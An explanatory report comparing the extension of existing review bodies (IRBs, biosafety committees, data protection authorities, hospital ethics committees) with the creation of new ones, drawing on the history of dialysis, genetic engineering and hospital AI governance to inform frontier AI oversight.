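# Overseeing a New Technology Through Existing Review Bodies or New Ones: The Record and the Choice for Frontier AI

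## What review bodies do, and the two ways to oversee a new technology

Governments control many kinds of risky work through review bodies. A review body is a committee or authority that checks proposed or ongoing work against set rules. It can approve, change, stop or penalise the work, or advise on it. Examples include a university committee that reads plans for drug trials and a national regulator that fines companies for misusing personal data.

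When a new technology needs oversight, a government can assign the task to an existing body or create a new one. Governments have faced this choice with genetic engineering, embryo research and nuclear power, and they now face it with frontier AI. A few developers make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Four kinds of review body

A hospital ethics committee helps patients, families and clinicians with hard decisions about care. Many American hospitals have one, and Hoffman and Tarzian trace this largely to a 1992 accreditation rule requiring hospitals to have a way to resolve ethical dilemmas.

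An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews genetic engineering research at institutions that receive funding for such work from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its members check that a project's procedures, staff and facilities are adequate and comply with the NIH's guidelines.

An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, reviews research on human subjects. Its members judge whether the risks to those people are reasonable and whether the researchers will obtain informed consent.

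A data protection authority (DPA) is an independent national regulator that enforces privacy law, which in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It investigates complaints from the public and can fine organisations that break the law.

These bodies differ in who must submit work to them, what they may consider, what they can order, and who pays and appoints them.

Whether a project must be submitted for review often depends on funding. Under eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), part of the online US Code of Federal Regulations, federally supported research on human subjects cannot begin until the institution certifies that an IRB has approved it. eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* (1981) extends IRB review to clinical investigations that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, whoever funds them. IBC review depends on a grant to the institution. According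 to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation with NIH support for this kind of work must put all such projects under the guidelines, including those that other funders pay for. A company with no NIH money has no such duty. A DPA mostly finds cases itself or learns of them from complainants, and a hospital ethics committee reviews a case when someone asks it to.

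A review body's remit can be narrower than its name suggests. An IRB weighs risks to the people in the study. Under the federal rules, it should leave aside the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A study that is safe for its volunteers can therefore pass even if others could later use the findings to do great damage. A DPA's remit is the processing of personal data, so a dangerous machine that handled no such data would fall outside it.

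Hospital ethics committees have the least power to order anything. AMA's *Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* (2022), an opinion in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, describes members as advisors and educators whose recommendations nobody has to accept, though a physician who rejects one should explain why. An IRB can approve a project, require changes, refuse it, or suspend it later. University officials can block a project the board has approved but cannot approve one it has refused. An IBC has the backing of the NIH, which can suspend or end an institution's grants for genetic engineering research. DPAs have the widest powers. The GDPR chapter on them, which Luxembourg's authority reprints as CNPD's *Independent supervisory authorities*, lets them demand information, enter premises, ban data processing and impose fines.

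The committees differ from the authority in who pays for them and who appoints their members. The institution under review normally houses and staffs its own ethics committee, IBC or IRB. For IRBs, federal rules limit the institution's influence by requiring at least five members, including at least one with no tie to the institution, and by barring members from voting on projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A DPA answers to the state, but its members take instructions from nobody. They serve terms of at least four years and direct their own staff, and the authority has a separate public budget. A government can dismiss members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

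### Extension, embedded units and dedicated bodies

Extension, or grafting, means giving oversight of a new technology to a body created for something else. A dedicated body is a separate institution that oversees one technology, with its own mandate, staff and budget. An embedded unit falls between the two. It is a new specialist office inside an existing department or agency, and it depends on that organisation for staff, money or legal powers. Several governments have chosen embedded units for AI since 2023. The host is the organisation that houses an embedded unit or receives a new task by extension.

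In practice the designs differ by degree. A legislature that wants risky AI experiments reviewed could tell IRBs to read the plans with their current members, or it could also pay for AI specialists to join the boards. Both are extension, though the second costs more. It could instead give the specialists their own office inside a health department and let them use the department's lawyers and inspection powers. If that office also had its own budget line and the right to demand documents, it would have most of what a dedicated body has, but the head of the department could still reorganise it. Even full separation leaves some ties to the rest of government. The legal scholar Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, notes that newly split American agencies still have government-wide duties such as environmental assessment and freedom of information.

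The designs also vary in how much power they give one agency to check another, which Biber describes as a continuum. At the weak end, an agency acts as a lobbyist, and its comments on a decision have little or no legal effect. At the strong end, it acts as a regulator and can block the decision, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. According to Biber, blocking powers do more to advance a neglected goal, but they lead to litigation or take up the time of the politicians who must enforce them. An AI testing unit could be at either end, depending on whether its host has to act on the results.

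### How old institutions take on new work

The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, name four ways that institutions change gradually. Their list follows Streeck and Thelen's (2005) scheme in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on rich democracies. They argue that the likely type of change depends on how easily opponents can veto it and how much discretion the existing rules leave to the people who interpret and enforce them. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

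| Mode of change | What happens to the rules | Conditions that favour it | What it could look like for a review body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old | Weak vetoes, little discretion | A statute abolishes a set of committees and creates an AI agency |
| Layering | New rules go on top of the old or beside them | Strong vetoes, little discretion | An amendment adds AI experiments to the work that IRBs review |
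| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world changes | Strong vetoes, wide discretion | Research moves to companies that the committees do not cover |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people put them to new uses | Weak vetoes, wide discretion | A DPA applies privacy law to the training of AI models |

Layering suits reformers who cannot change the original rules. In one of Mahoney and Thelen's examples, conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, but they added voluntary private ones alongside them. Small additions like this can accumulate until the institution works quite differently.

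Conversion needs no new legislation, only people willing to reinterpret an existing law. This is possible because no rule is precise enough to cover every situation, and enforcers fill the gaps. Mahoney and Thelen show how far this can go using the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made weak, more or less deliberately, in 1964. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

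The scope for conversion depends on how a body's rules are worded. The GDPR requires DPAs to monitor developments in information technology that affect personal data, which gives a willing authority considerable scope. IRBs have very little, even if they are willing, because their rule instructs them to leave long-range effects aside. Getting them to weigh the social effects of AI research would probably require changing that rule.

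The typology only partly matches the choice between extending existing bodies and creating a dedicated one. Mahoney and Thelen's definition of layering includes new institutions that legislators place beside old ones, so an AI agency that left every existing regulator in place would also count as layering.

### Why agencies neglect some of their goals

Making an existing review body oversee a new technology leaves that body with at least two jobs. Biber's article is about what happens to such agencies. It starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal (here mainly Congress) gives tasks to an agent (the agency) and rewards it according to results.

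Effort on one task can make an agent's other tasks easier, in which case the tasks are complements, or harder, in which case they are substitutes. Tasks also differ in how accurately the principal can measure the outcome. An agent with several tasks will put its effort into those that are measured well and complement one another, and will neglect a task that is hard to measure and makes the others harder. Biber stresses that this can happen even when the agency shares its principal's aims and no industry has captured it. The argument requires only that the principal cannot be sure of the agency's commitment and so has to reward what it can see.

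His main example is the US Forest Service, which must manage the national forests for timber, water, wildlife and recreation. Timber is easy to count, unlike the quality of a wildlife habitat or a view. The Service judged its field staff by timber quotas, and in the 1950s more than 90 percent of its professional employees were foresters, whose training also favoured timber. In 1960 Congress wrote the other goals into statute, but the Service remained strongly oriented towards timber for many years. Biber acknowledges that members of Congress were also pressing for more logging and that part of the Service's budget came from timber sales, so the case does not isolate the effect of measurement.

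*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a statistical study of a wide range of US federal agencies, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse. How the programmes interacted seems to have mattered more than how many there were. Performance suffered largely where an agency had to both support and restrain the same target, which left its staff unsure of their priorities.

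Both findings apply to the oversight of technology. Nobody can count the accidents that a safety reviewer prevents, but the applications an office clears each month are easy to count. A host that also promotes the industry it reviews has the kind of conflict that the 2018 study describes. A dedicated body can also have conflicting goals. The FDA has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and get good ones to patients quickly, and Biber lists it among his multiple-goal agencies.

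One remedy is to split the goals between agencies, as Congress did in 2002 when it divided the immigration service into three parts. A new agency can then hire for its own mission and work out how to measure it. But Biber thinks this remedy has limited use, because many goals concern the same object. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on one piece of land would spend their time negotiating with each other, or would need yet another agency to coordinate them. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating the missions inside one organisation, which is roughly what an embedded unit does, can also lead to neglected goals and failures of coordination.

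### What a reviewer needs

Whatever its design, a review body needs the capacity to do its task. Capacity has five parts, and each has a simple test:

- Legal reach: do the founding rules cover this developer, this activity and this kind of harm?
- Expertise: could the reviewers find a serious mistake in a technical submission without the developer's help?
- Staff time: at the expected caseload, does each case get enough hours for someone to read it properly and ask questions?
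- Independence: can the reviewers refuse a project without putting their jobs or their budget at risk?
- Access: can the body get the records, systems and premises it needs when the developer says no?

Existing law covers these points unevenly. The GDPR has detailed rules on independence and access, but on staff time it requires only that each state provide the resources "necessary for the effective performance" of the authority's tasks. The American rules require "sufficient staff" to support an IRB. Neither sets a ratio of reviewers to cases. An IRB that lacks expertise in a subject may invite outside specialists, who can advise but cannot vote.

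### The tasks in frontier AI oversight

For frontier AI, the work comes down to five tasks:

1. testing a model before its release;
2. checking developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which a company explains how it will assess and manage severe risks;
3. receiving reports of incidents;
4. examining models that a developer uses only inside the company;
5. ordering a halt.

A legislature can address some of these and leave others alone, as California did in SB 53. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists four duties for certain developers. They must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The office already handled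 other emergencies, so this part of the law extends an existing body.

The pre-release report is the developer's own account of its model. In testing, the first task, the reviewer runs the experiments, which requires access to the model and people who know how to probe it. Checking a framework involves both reading it and finding out whether the company follows it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, records that large developers must implement their frameworks as well as publish them, with civil penalties for violations.

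Incident reports need a channel and someone to read them. According to Plural Policy's digest of the bill, the Office of Emergency Services must set up a way for both developers and the public to submit reports.

Models that stay inside the company are harder to oversee because no customer or outside researcher sees them. The same digest describes a confidential way for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to a California Assembly analysis, catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A body that only receives summaries depends on the developer to notice the danger and describe it fairly. To examine the model itself, the body would need a power closer to a DPA's right to enter premises and inspect equipment.

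The four duties that Mayer Brown lists do not include ordering a halt. Older review bodies have versions of this power. An IRB can suspend approval of research that has led to unexpected serious harm, and a DPA can impose a temporary or permanent ban on processing. A halt to a frontier model could mean stopping its training, its release or its use inside the company, and a body with authority over only one of these could not stop the other two.

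## Hospital ethics committees, from dialysis in 1962 to clinical AI

American hospitals first turned to committees for ethical choices when new machines could keep people alive but doctors could not treat everyone, or did not know when to stop treatment. The best-known early case involved the artificial kidney.

### The Seattle committee

Around 1960, doctors in Seattle developed a plastic tube that stayed in a patient's forearm, so nurses could connect the patient to an artificial kidney twice a week for life. Alexander (1962) reported in *Life* magazine that kidney disease killed about 100,000 Americans a year and that about one in 50 of them was suitable for the treatment. The centre at Swedish Hospital expected to have room for ten patients by the end of 1962, at $15,000 each per year.

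The county medical society had seven anonymous volunteers choose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They first met in the summer of 1961. A board of physicians screened out candidates who were medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and the doctors advised the committee to reject children and anyone over 45. The members had no other guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one of the doctors who briefed them said later.

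The members made up their own criteria. They accepted only residents of Washington State, because state taxes had helped pay for the research, and they weighed each candidate's age, sex, dependants, income, education, occupation and emotional stability. Alexander used members' memories to reconstruct a meeting with five candidates for two places. The surgeon took one man's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. After an hour and a half they chose the churchgoer and an aircraft worker with six children.

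This committee had more power than most hospital ethics committees have today, because it decided who got treatment. But it had no training or staff, and its only expert help came from the doctors who sat in on meetings. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to patients with kidney failure, so hospitals no longer had to ration dialysis in this way.

### Ventilators, newborns and accreditation

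Ventilators raised the question of when to stop treatment. In 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. Her father asked the New Jersey courts for authority to have her ventilator removed. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ruled that it could be removed if her guardian and family wanted it, her doctors saw no reasonable possibility that she would regain consciousness, and a hospital ethics committee or similar body agreed. Nobody involved would then face civil or criminal liability.

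The ruling gave the committee something close to a veto. Although it was called an ethics committee, its main task was to judge whether the patient could recover, which is a medical question. The court did not provide for training or staff.

The next addition concerned newborns. In 1982 a baby with Down syndrome died in Bloomington, Indiana, after his parents refused surgery on his blocked oesophagus. The Reagan administration responded with rules against withholding treatment from disabled infants, and from 1984 it encouraged hospitals to set up infant care review committees to draft policies and advise on individual cases. If parents refused treatment that the committee thought necessary, the committee could recommend that the hospital go to court or to a child protection agency. Federal guidelines suggested who should sit on the committees, but hospitals could choose whether to create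 them and had to provide the staff.

The Joint Commission, a private body, issued the 1992 accreditation rule. Faihs writes in *Clinical Ethics Consultation* that the rule applies to every hospital the commission accredits. A hospital could comply by using a committee, a small team or a single consultant. The work now covered every kind of patient, but most of the people doing it could only give advice.

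### Two national surveys

The physician Ellen Fox and two colleagues ran the first national survey of hospital ethics consultation in 1999 and 2000 and published it in 2007. They contacted a random sample of 600 general hospitals, and 87.4 percent answered. The results worried bioethicists, and professional bodies responded with practice standards, a code of ethics and eventually a certification programme for ethics consultants.

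Fox, Danis and colleagues repeated the survey in 2017 and 2018 to see what had changed, and reported the results in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2021). They again sampled 600 hospitals, looked for the person most involved in ethics work at each, and received full or partial answers from 462 (77.1 percent).

| | First survey | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
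| Median cases per service per year | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated cases per year, all US general hospitals | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Practitioners with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Practitioners who learned without direct supervision | 45% | 41.3% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluate their service | 28% | 19.1% |
| Respondents who thought funding was sufficient | 83% | 56.5% |

The changes in training were not statistically significant. The number of cases nearly doubled, but almost all of the growth was in hospitals with at least 400 beds. The median was 32 cases a year in hospitals with 500 beds or more and one case in those with fewer than 100. None of these smallest hospitals reported formally evaluating their service, compared with about half of major teaching hospitals. A quarter of the hospitals that did evaluate their service relied entirely on the team's own review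 of its past cases.

Fox and colleagues suspect that the improvement efforts mainly reached large teaching hospitals with links to academic bioethics. Respondents in small hospitals were much happier with their funding than those in the largest ones, probably because a service with one case a year costs very little. All these answers are self-reported, and the researchers presume most came from memory.

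### Why caseload matters

A service at the survey's medians would handle three cases a year, with four people working on each case and seven sharing the work. Each member would take part in fewer than two cases a year on average, and could wait years to see a second dispute about withdrawing a ventilator. New members would have no experienced colleague to learn from, and three cases a year would be too few to show whether the service gives good advice.

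One reply is that local members, unlike an outside expert, know the hospital's doctors and routines, may know the community, and can go to the bedside. The survey offers some support for this. About 91 percent of services often or always talked one-on-one with clinical staff, and 63 percent often or always observed the patient directly. But 30 percent did not regularly have one-on-one talks with patients or their families, so local committees do not always use their advantage.

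Hospitals can also share an ethics service, which raises its caseload without moving the work far from each hospital. About a quarter of hospitals have an ethics service that covers more than one hospital.

Local knowledge is valuable for working out why a family and a surgeon disagree, but much less useful for judging whether a commercial algorithm misses cases of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Judging the algorithm takes data and someone who can analyse them.

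### Who oversees clinical AI

Many hospitals now use predictive AI to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or miss an appointment. IRBs review research on patients, so they usually do not review a tool that a hospital buys for routine care. The hospital itself has to decide who will check the tool.

Most hospitals that use predictive AI have set up a new body to oversee it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey to which about half of the hospitals responded. Among those using predictive AI in 2024, 66 percent had a committee or task force specifically for it. But 56 percent used a committee with a wider remit, such as one for clinical decision support, either in addition or instead, and 74 percent named more than one responsible party. The questionnaire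 did not list ethics committees, so it cannot show how many of them took on AI.

A hospital's AI committee resembles an embedded unit because it depends on the hospital for its members and budget. It may have better technical expertise than an ethics committee, but it is no more independent of the hospital that wants to use the software.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance leans towards extending existing review bodies rather than creating new ones. It does not require a separate team to govern AI, and it advises hospitals to use existing quality and safety structures for monitoring where possible. Whoever leads should have technology expertise, "ideally in AI if available". Before buying a tool, hospitals should ask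 the vendor how it tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles their own patients. After that, they should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. The guidance also recommends voluntary, confidential reporting of AI-related safety events to an independent organisation.

### How many hospitals test their models

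A model that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients or record-keeping. A hospital tests accuracy locally by comparing the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes. Two common measures are sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. The hospital tests for bias by comparing error rates between groups, such as false-alarm rates for patients of different races.

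Chang and colleagues found that 82 percent of hospitals using predictive AI tested at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 74 percent tested some for bias. Fewer tested all or most of them:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
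| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |

The figures come from hospital staff, typically the chief information officer, and do not measure how good the tests were. In 2024, 15 percent of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether it tested for bias.

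The difference between system members and independent hospitals is much larger than the difference between large and small hospitals. In testing for accuracy, it grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. One plausible reason is that a system can employ one team of analysts to test a model for all its hospitals. But these comparisons don't adjust for other differences between system members and independent hospitals, including their money and software.

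Money seems to affect how hospitals oversee AI. A study in *Health Affairs* found that better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that the study also linked testing to high operating margins and to membership of a health system. Planned budgets provide weaker evidence. According to Advisory Board (2025), a market research firm surveyed 182 hospital leaders and found that large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8 percent of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3 percent at small hospitals, whose budgets are presumably much smaller.

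Even with enough money, a small hospital would have trouble testing a model on its own patients. Suppose it has 20 sepsis cases in a year and the model flags 16 of them. The measured sensitivity is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent, so the model could be poor or excellent. If a hospital system has 500 cases and the model flags 400, the sensitivity is also 80 percent, but the interval narrows to about 76 to 83 percent. Testing for bias is harder still, because the small hospital has to divide its few cases into groups. Ethics committees have the same caseload problem, and pooling cases across hospitals would help with both.

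### The position in 2026

The amount of AI to oversee has grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81 percent of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Generative AI, which produces text or other content, was in use at 77 percent of hospitals, most often to write up notes from recordings of appointments. The share using generative AI built into the electronic health record roughly doubled in a year, from 31.5 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025. Hospitals with at least one AI application reported an average of about nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey. An AI committee therefore has far more to review than the median ethics service, which has three cases, and it has to review each tool again when the software or the patients change.

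Generative AI is also harder to test. A hospital can compare a prediction of sepsis with what happened to the patient, but a summary of an appointment has no single correct version. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) describes the science of checking such tools as still emerging. It also reports that about a third of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 did not test most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after introduction. Of the hospitals in that third, 28 percent were already using generative AI.

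The main new check in 2026 is the Joint Commission's private, voluntary certification of hospitals for responsible use of AI. CHAI has published detailed playbooks to go with the 2025 guidance. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the certification assesses whether an organisation has sound governance and practices, but does not evaluate individual AI products. A certified hospital could therefore still use a model that works badly on its patients. The 1992 accreditation rule had a similar limit. A quarter of a century later, most hospitals had an ethics service, but fewer than a fifth formally evaluated it.

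Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, that the certification programme should suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first health system to earn the certificate. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, reported in August that the health system had been refining its AI governance for years. An independent hospital that does not yet test its models would need to build much more before it could apply.

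## Genetic engineering, 1974 to 2019: a funder's committees instead of an independent commission

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They copied the product, called recombinant DNA, inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which grows quickly and cheaply in a laboratory. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some of the scientists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread. Congress considered an independent commission but never created one, and the United States gave oversight of the work to the agency that funded most of it.

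### From a letter to the Guidelines

The first warnings came from the researchers. At a conference in 1973 they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy chose Paul Berg of Stanford University to lead the work. Berg had already postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey virus, known to cause tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*.

Berg and ten others published their answer as a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the director of the NIH, their main funder, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards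 and write guidelines.

The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that year. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether the pause could end. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting in detail. Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH later in 1975 and led its handling of the controversy. Berg drew up the final guest list. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone, but the conference never formally discussed it. On the last morning the participants approved a provisional statement, with four or five people voting against it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, protested that he could not support a text whose wording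 he had not seen.

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. It sets out four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. For riskier work, researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. Protection would be strictest at first, and the scientists planned to relax it as they learned more about the risks.

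The RAC held its first meeting the day after the conference ended and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then worked on a fuller version, which Fredrickson released as the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

### Two levels of review and one sanction

Each institution had to set up a committee, later called an IBC, to review its own experiments. The RAC advised the NIH director on the rules and on the cases the Guidelines reserved for national review.

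The only penalty for violating the Guidelines was loss of NIH funding, which also limited whom they could legally bind. NIH (1976) announced that they were binding on its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other laboratories were expected, but not required, to follow them.

Some officials in the NIH's parent department wanted formal regulations instead of guidelines, according to *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research*, a chapter in the Institute of Medicine's 2014 review of the RAC. Fredrickson disagreed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he thought scientists would accept guidelines more readily and the NIH could revise them faster than Congress could revise a law. He also saw no need for new oversight arrangements beyond the RAC, because researchers were used to having panels of NIH experts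 judge their work. The RAC was in effect a unit embedded in the NIH, which held the only sanction.

Fredrickson was right that the NIH could change its rules quickly. By January 1979 no genetic engineering experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm, and the NIH eased the containment rules for these experiments. In the same revision, it made the institutions that did the research responsible for interpreting and enforcing the Guidelines, which gave local committees more authority.

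In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked for lay members on the RAC, including a lay chairman. Fredrickson worried that they would not follow the science, but he later decided that they had helped to calm the politics.

### Cambridge wants a separate enforcer

Harvard's plan for a new genetics laboratory alarmed its neighbours in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held a televised hearing on the day the Guidelines came out, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) quotes one councillor, David Clem, who objected that the country was allowing "one agency with a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research" and assuming that the same agency could regulate it without bias. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had made much the same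 point, calling the arrangement an irreconcilable conflict of interest.

The NIH has defended its role by pointing to its expertise. It ran the country's leading biomedical laboratories and its staff understood the experiments, so it could set standards that made technical sense and that scientists respected. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, was still defending the arrangement in 2022, when she told Undark that the agency's mission is to fund research responsibly and that oversight is the "responsible" part. But she also said that the NIH does not audit local committees, because that "isn't really our role as a funder".

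The Cambridge city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research in the summer of 1976 and extended it by four months while a citizens' board studied the question, according to the Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper. The board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH Guidelines. The city then passed its own rules, which made the NIH's standards enforceable locally. They require anyone doing recombinant DNA research to have an IBC, with or without NIH money, and allow an independent city committee to review proposals.

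I think the Cambridge settlement answers a good deal of the NIH's argument.

The NIH's expertise is a good reason to let it write the technical rules, which Cambridge adopted, but a much weaker reason to let a funder be the only body that checks compliance. Few other cities copied Cambridge, so most of the country kept the NIH's system of oversight.

### The Kennedy bill

In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed a dedicated federal commission to license laboratories nationwide, inspect them and fine violators. The fullest description of his bill is in an article opposing it, Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, published that year. When the bill stalled, House members prepared a milder two-year measure, which their staff member Burke Zimmerman explained in a memo (Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*).

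| | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Kennedy bill, 1977 | House interim bill, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | NIH, with the RAC and local committees | Independent federal commission | Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare |
| Research covered | NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors | All recombinant DNA research | All recombinant DNA research, public and private |
| Inspection | No federal inspectorate | Teams of federal inspectors | The Secretary, who could delegate to local committees |
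| Penalties | Loss of NIH funding | Loss of licence, fines of up to $10,000 a day | Loss of department grants, a $5,000 fine or an injunction |

Scientists led the opposition to Kennedy's bill. In June 1977, 137 participants in the conference series that had raised the alarm four years earlier signed a letter to Congress against it. One senior biologist compared the bill to Lysenkoism, the Soviet state's imposition of false genetics on its scientists. The historian Susan Wright told Undark that major scientific organisations rallied to defeat the bill.

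The evidence was also weakening Kennedy's case. By April 1977 Berg, Cohen and others who had called for caution thought they had greatly overstated the danger, and their change of mind made a licensing law harder to pass. Scientists meeting at Falmouth that year dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen.

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and they disagreed about who should oversee the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire* describes rival Senate versions, some giving the job to the health secretary and one to a special regulatory committee. Members also fought over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Universities lobbied hard for the override, including Harvard after its trouble with the city of Cambridge, and environmental groups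 lobbied against it.

Zimmerman thought the disagreement about safety was much smaller than it looked. Everyone involved expected the standards to be the NIH's, he wrote, but the 1977 bills contained so much administrative detail that they drew too many amendments to pass. He was promoting a replacement bill, so he had a reason to blame the drafting, but his account fits the outcome. The interim bill, which would have kept the NIH's standards and added inspection and fines, also failed, even though Fredrickson personally endorsed it.

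The health secretary could have regulated recombinant DNA without a new act of Congress. The Public Health Service Act already let the secretary make and enforce rules against the spread of communicable disease, and the Environmental Defense Fund had suggested using that power for recombinant DNA in 1976. Mahoney and Thelen call putting an old rule to a new use "conversion". The administration concluded that this would be legal but would set a bad precedent, because officials could then use the same clause to regulate many other activities.

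It therefore remained unclear whether private companies had to follow the Guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine, federal agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories in the field comply. Yet Zimmerman still said that extending the Guidelines to private work required a law. In later years many companies complied voluntarily, and those working with NIH-funded universities often had to.

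Kennedy lost because the danger seemed to be shrinking, the scientists were organised and Congress could not agree on the details. None of this settled whether a funder can police its own grantees.

### Three agencies for the products

By the mid-1980s companies had products to sell, and the question of whether to create a new oversight body came up again. The White House proposed a Coordinated Framework in 1984 and issued a revised version in 1986, which created no new regulator. Under existing laws, the FDA would handle engineered drugs and foods, the Department of Agriculture crops and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides and certain microbes.

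This was extension on a large scale, and it drew early complaints. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, pointed out that Congress had written these laws for finished products, while much of the work needing oversight was still research. She thought the resulting rules satisfied nobody and were likely to become more complicated. Coordination was also difficult. Five agencies formed a committee in 1986 to keep their biotechnology rules consistent, but by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend until the others agreed to reform it.

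Later reviews found gaps in supervision and in legal reach. In 2005 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that the department lacked basic information about field trials it had approved, including where some of the crops were growing. A National Academies committee concluded in 2017 that the agencies had defined their jurisdictions in ways that could leave some products uncovered and others under more than one regulator. For example, the Department of Agriculture's power over engineered plants came from laws against plant pests, and in 2011 it decided that it could not regulate a new herbicide-tolerant bluegrass because the developer had not used any genetic material from a pest.

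### The RAC turns to human patients

While the three agencies divided up the products, the RAC took on gene transfer, the practice of putting genetic material into a patient's cells, usually to treat a disease. In 1980 it emerged that an American researcher had tried this on patients in Italy and Israel to avoid the RAC. The NIH barred the researcher from funding, the strongest penalty it could impose.

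The RAC prepared for human trials unusually early. After a presidential commission raised ethical questions about gene therapy in 1982, the NIH set up a subcommittee under an ethicist, LeRoy Walters. In 1985, well before anyone submitted a human trial, the subcommittee produced a list of more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. The RAC approved its first trial in 1988, after a delay caused by the investigators, who did not want to hand over safety data they hoped to publish.

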